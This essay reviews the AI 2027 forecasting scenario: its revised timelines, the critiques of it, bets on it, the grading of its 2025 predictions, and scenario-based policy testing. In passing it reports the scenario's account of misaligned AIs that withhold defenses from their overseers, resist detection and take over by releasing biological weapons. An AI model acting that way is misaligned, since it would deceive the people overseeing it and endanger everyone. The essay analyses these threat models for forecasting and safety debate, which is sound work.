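The AI 2027 team revised its forecasts several times after the launch, and comparing them takes care because the milestones changed too. The superhuman coder of 2025 had to match what a company's whole coding staff could do with thirty copies of every person, each working thirty times as fast. The team later switched to an easier milestone, the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

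| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's medians | Lifland's medians |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030; AGI: 2031 |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029; AGI: 2030 | Automated coder: 2032; AGI: 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: earlier by a similar amount |

The table's two-year change understates how far Lifland's coding forecast moved back, because his 2026 date was for an easier milestone. Subtracting one median from another can also be misleading. His medians for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter. The two figures can differ when both forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

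The press confused these figures in January 2026, when *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the article compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's result for median settings, and implied that those settings were Kokotajlo's when they were Lifland's. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's new AGI median of 2035 makes AGI seem to have slipped by eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by two years and Lifland's by four. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. Its website did label the settings as Lifland's, but the team changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway.

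Lifland's AXRP interview came out in August 2026 but was recorded before the April revision, so the later dates he gives in it were already out of date. It still shows how wide his uncertainty was, since he put the 20th percentile for the automated coder at about the end of 2027 and the 75th in the late 2030s or around 2040. The revisions in both directions fit within that range, but they are harder to reconcile with a story that dates its milestones to the month. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, and somewhat more confidence in them.

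By late November 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was again close to the date in AI 2027's title. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast conversation with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", though it might take until 2028 or 2029. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, for which his median in April had been mid-2028. Patel introduced him as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that people would probably *lose control* of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

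Patel asked how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself without more computer chips. Erdil accepted that better AI would use the existing chips more efficiently, but saw too little evidence that the gains would compound long enough to fit ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thought progress would probably accelerate a great deal once AI could do all the research, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

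## What a concrete scenario is for, and what this one achieved

Kokotajlo sees detailed scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting and does not claim that they are the best way to put a date on AGI. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, he told Collier (2026) that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. The case for scenarios rests on several claims, each of which could be true or false on its own: writing out every step shows an author which ideas don't work, a story gives people something definite to disagree about, people can check its dated predictions later, and it may provoke someone to write a better one.

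### Finding the plot holes

Kokotajlo has found that when he writes a scenario, a future that sounds crazy sometimes turns out to consist of steps that each make sense, and one that sounds reasonable can have plot holes he can't fix. While writing his 2021 story, he had to decide what chatbots would say when users asked whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would start with flat denials, then the market would push them towards more interesting answers. He told Collier that he only thought of the question because he had reached that part of the story. He considered his answer partly right, but thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

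But writers find only the holes they think to look for. The AI assistants in the same story play video games with their users, and Kokotajlo had not considered that processing all that video would cost a lot and earn little. A reader of AI 2027, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 lets the committee lock its shared memory without fighting back, when it could presumably tell that people had caught it. Kokotajlo had already thought of this but had not changed the story. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, he suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at company politics, and that readers could otherwise take the point as an objection to the slowdown ending.

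It can also be hard to tell what a failure to write a story means. *What 2026 looks like* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted a story that gave world GDP for every year up to the intelligence explosion. He said he could not write a consistent one "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". Slow takeoffs may be unlikely, or a fast story may just be easier to write because it has fewer years to fill and fewer human reactions to work out. The same doubt applies to the AI 2027 team's failed attempts to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within months.

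### Something definite to disagree about

People who argue about "fast takeoff" or a "multipolar world" (one with several competing powers) often picture different things. The exchange with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best evidence that a story can help with this.

Buterin expected AI to advance more slowly than in AI 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he put the dates aside and disputed the step in the race ending where AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argued that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. But the story also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he thought a world that advanced should be able to protect itself against a virus. He suggested that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections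 threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an eighteenfold reduction, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Buterin accepted that a war fought with engineered diseases would still be extremely dangerous, but he thought a high chance of even partial failure might deter the AI from attacking.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that people could defeat any particular attack if a rival company had a friendly AI that was nearly as capable. His story has no such rival; the most capable AIs are all misaligned, and they design everyone's defenses. He also suspected that a real takeover would be messier than the one in AI 2027, which the team had kept simple partly to save words.

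The researcher Tom Davidson doubted that an AI could withhold defenses without being caught. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the fifty most promising ideas, ask human experts for fifty more, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that the staff would never agree on what a gap in the list meant. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought it would make a real difference if the whole company was determined to build defenses. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be "a different situation" from the one he had imagined, in which the leaders trust the AI and only a few junior employees are afraid of it.

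The argument began with viruses and arrived at whether a company's leaders would still distrust an AI that was doing most of their work. This is a crux, and the participants would have had trouble reaching it from a phrase like "loss of control".

Detail doesn't prevent misunderstanding, though. In a LessWrong discussion of the critique *AGI probably not 2027*, a reader complained that AI 2027 flattered the Trump administration by giving it implausible foresight. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had meant to show the opposite, an "incompetent, bumbling government" at the mercy of lobbyists and chief executives.

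### Whether critics owe a scenario

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027 in three to five pages. He asked for one page on defensive technology that people could start building now, one on where the story changes course, and up to three on how humanity gets through to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems. For instance, it might be 2028 before anyone could build the defensive AI, and by then OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining whoever tried. A reader named Shanzson took up the challenge instead, writing what he called a "Vitalik-inspired" version in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

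The demand goes back to 2021, when Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that anyone who later held the story's errors against his judgment should produce an equally detailed story of their own from that year that had turned out better. This is a reasonable test of judgment. Every detailed story gets something wrong, so we can't judge an author much by errors alone unless someone else made fewer.

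However, a critic who thinks one step fails doesn't need to write an alternative scenario. If the AI's attack only works on people without defenses, and Buterin can show that people would have defenses, the ending fails as written, regardless of what would happen instead. Asking critics for a full scenario also makes criticism more work, and people with one good objection may keep it to themselves. Davidson and Finnveden each moved the discussion forward in a few paragraphs.

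Still, refuting a step achieves little if another could take its place. The alignment researcher Abram Demski answered Buterin that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any a human could think of, and Lifland told AXRP that once misaligned AIs are running everything, the outcome is "overdetermined". They may well be right, but this defense makes the detail less valuable. Readers can test a story only if they know which steps its conclusion depends on, and AI 2027 does not identify those steps.

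Buterin does need to say more about his own proposals. He wanted people to spread defensive technology and capable AI widely instead of helping one well-meaning company win. That only works if somebody builds the defenses in time, so Kokotajlo was right to ask who would build them and when.

### Rivals and bets

Alexander wanted the scenario to be specific enough that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put that remark at the top of a list of counter-predictions. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would not have substantially sped up software projects, Chinese spies would not have stolen any model's weights, and most people in the field would accept that large language models had reached a plateau. The software prediction looked doubtful by late 2026, given how much code AI was writing.

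A member of the AI 2027 team replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median expectation. Asked for a median date for the superhuman coder, Lunt gave 2050 and called the guess "essentially worthless". Lifland's median at launch had been 2030. Both sides thought a superhuman coder would probably not arrive in 2027, the year they had seemed to disagree about. The twenty-year gap between their medians came out only in the comments. Much the same happened with Yitzi's alternative story, which the team welcomed as just what they had hoped for, although their medians already allowed for shocks like the ones in it.

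The team also invited skeptics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that most of the offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They asked for conditional bets about what would follow *if* one happened, because those would test other parts of the scenario, which contains hundreds of details.

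In a more unusual bet, Jan Kulveit wagered that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. A panel drawn from three named people, including Philip Tetlock, and the top three AIs of the day will judge in April 2028. The team wins $800 if the new scenario is at least as accurate and pays $100 if it isn't, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is one in nine. The team's blog post joked that offering such odds was "criminal" and amounted to giving Kulveit money. Taken literally, this means its writer put the chance that AI 2027 would match its predecessor below one in nine.

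A prediction about public opinion shows more clearly how a specific number makes a forecast easier to check. In *AI 2027*, only 4% of Americans name AI in 2027 when the polling company Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how upset the public would be about AI that can hack on its own. The authors replied that the poll's results are hard to shift, since climate change had recently scored 1%. In the July 2026 poll by Gallup (2026), fewer than 0.5% named "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table puts that category at 1% in each of the next two polls. The share could still jump in 2027, but so far 4% looks too high, if anything, rather than too low as the critic expected.

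Lifland was disappointed by how little good work of this kind followed. He told AXRP that AI 2027 had received about as much attention as his 90th-percentile expectation, but that the alternative scenarios "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He still thought people who came to AI safety through AI 2027 understood the danger more clearly than if they had come another way.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

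In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the first nine months of the story against events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that the world kept up with the story and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%. Some of the individual results were:

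| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. As in the story, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Specialized coding agents caught on quickly, also as predicted.

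The overall figure depends a good deal on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this a worse measure because it gives more weight to categories in which AI 2027 happens to make several predictions. If four revenue predictions came in at 100% and one benchmark prediction at 40%, the average would be 88% by prediction and 70% by category. For AI 2027, the choice of method matters at least as much as the new data that arrived between February and July.

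The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline. METR's time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the incorrect graph the team had published. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. The authors used the 65% figure but expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they estimated that the takeoff would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

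The authors were grading themselves on the part of the story they had always called the best grounded. A pace measures only how far the world has moved along the story's path, not whether that path leads to an AI with goals of its own. And because the authors' median forecasts were later than the story's dates, they should have expected a pace below 100%.

### The record of the 2021 story

Kokotajlo's earlier story has run its full course, and it held up well enough to unsettle Collier, who found parts of AI 2027 implausible. The main hits and misses that they discussed were:

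| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion |
| By 2024 the US and China are fighting over chips with export controls | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| In 2024 new factories ease the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
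| In 2025 developers improve AI by letting it run longer before answering, instead of making it bigger | Largely right |
| In 2025 and 2026 companies build agents by training language models on games, starting with *Diplomacy* | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research |
| By 2026 AI propaganda has divided the internet into separate ideological territories | This did not happen, though Kokotajlo is unsure how much hidden influence AI has |

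Kokotajlo's 2021 story was most accurate about what AI would be able to do and least accurate about politics and factories, which is a reason to trust the technical half of AI 2027 more than its spies, treaties and committee votes. Kokotajlo said that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years and that many of the predictions were too vague to score properly. When Collier asked how much the record should raise her confidence in him, he answered "not zero, but not infinite". AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead, but it has to get more technological changes right, including AI that keeps learning on the job, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion itself. People also still discuss the 2021 story because it did well, and a fair test of the method would include the stories that everyone has forgotten.

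### One story, several stories or a set of probabilities

Organizations that plan with scenarios usually write more than one. The oil company Shell made the practice famous in the early 1970s. Before the 1973 oil crisis, its planners had asked managers to think through several futures, including one in which the price of oil rose sharply. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also wrote five, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff.

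Presenting several scenarios keeps readers from treating one as *the* future, but it also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If five scenarios cover everything from stagnation to superintelligence and none has a probability attached, almost any outcome will resemble one of them. AI 2027 took a larger risk of being wrong, which made it possible to calculate a pace.

Probabilistic forecasts are even easier to score, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But a list of probabilities doesn't explain how one event would lead to another or which questions to ask. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Planners would write several scenarios, identify early events that would suggest the world was heading towards each, and ask forecasters for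 the probabilities of those events. AI 2027 did part of this, with a scenario, separate forecasts and a later grading. It lacked equally developed rival scenarios, so readers could see that the world was moving at 65% of one scenario's pace, but not whether another scenario fit better.

### Testing policies with stories

Since AI 2027, the team has argued for using scenarios to test policies as well as to predict events. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the plan.

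One example is liability law, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events then follow AI 2027. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold and doesn't know whether it is aligned. Its Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it hardly affects this decision, because no court would be left to award damages after an AI takeover.

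Supporters of liability can answer that they are worried about other threats, such as criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still be working in those cases. AI Futures Project accepts this, and agrees that a policy may be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. The test therefore shows that liability fails in one scenario, and people still have to argue about how likely that scenario is.

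The method also changed the team's own plans. While writing a new scenario about how the US government should act, they wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then they realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and gave that work a higher priority in their actual recommendations.

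The essay acknowledges that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and that writing one can make them more confident while they remain confused about whatever they skipped over. They may also become attached to a single future, so the essay recommends policies that would work in many. One of its tests for a story is whether everyone in it is following their own interests. A reader objected that this test doesn't work for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs seemed to the reader to come from ego or whim.

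AI Futures Project published its next major scenario, AI 2040, in July 2026. AI 2040 recommends a course of action, and advice can be good even if governments ignore it, so the scenario has to be graded differently from AI 2027. Critics can still check whether each government and company in it would have a reason to act as described.
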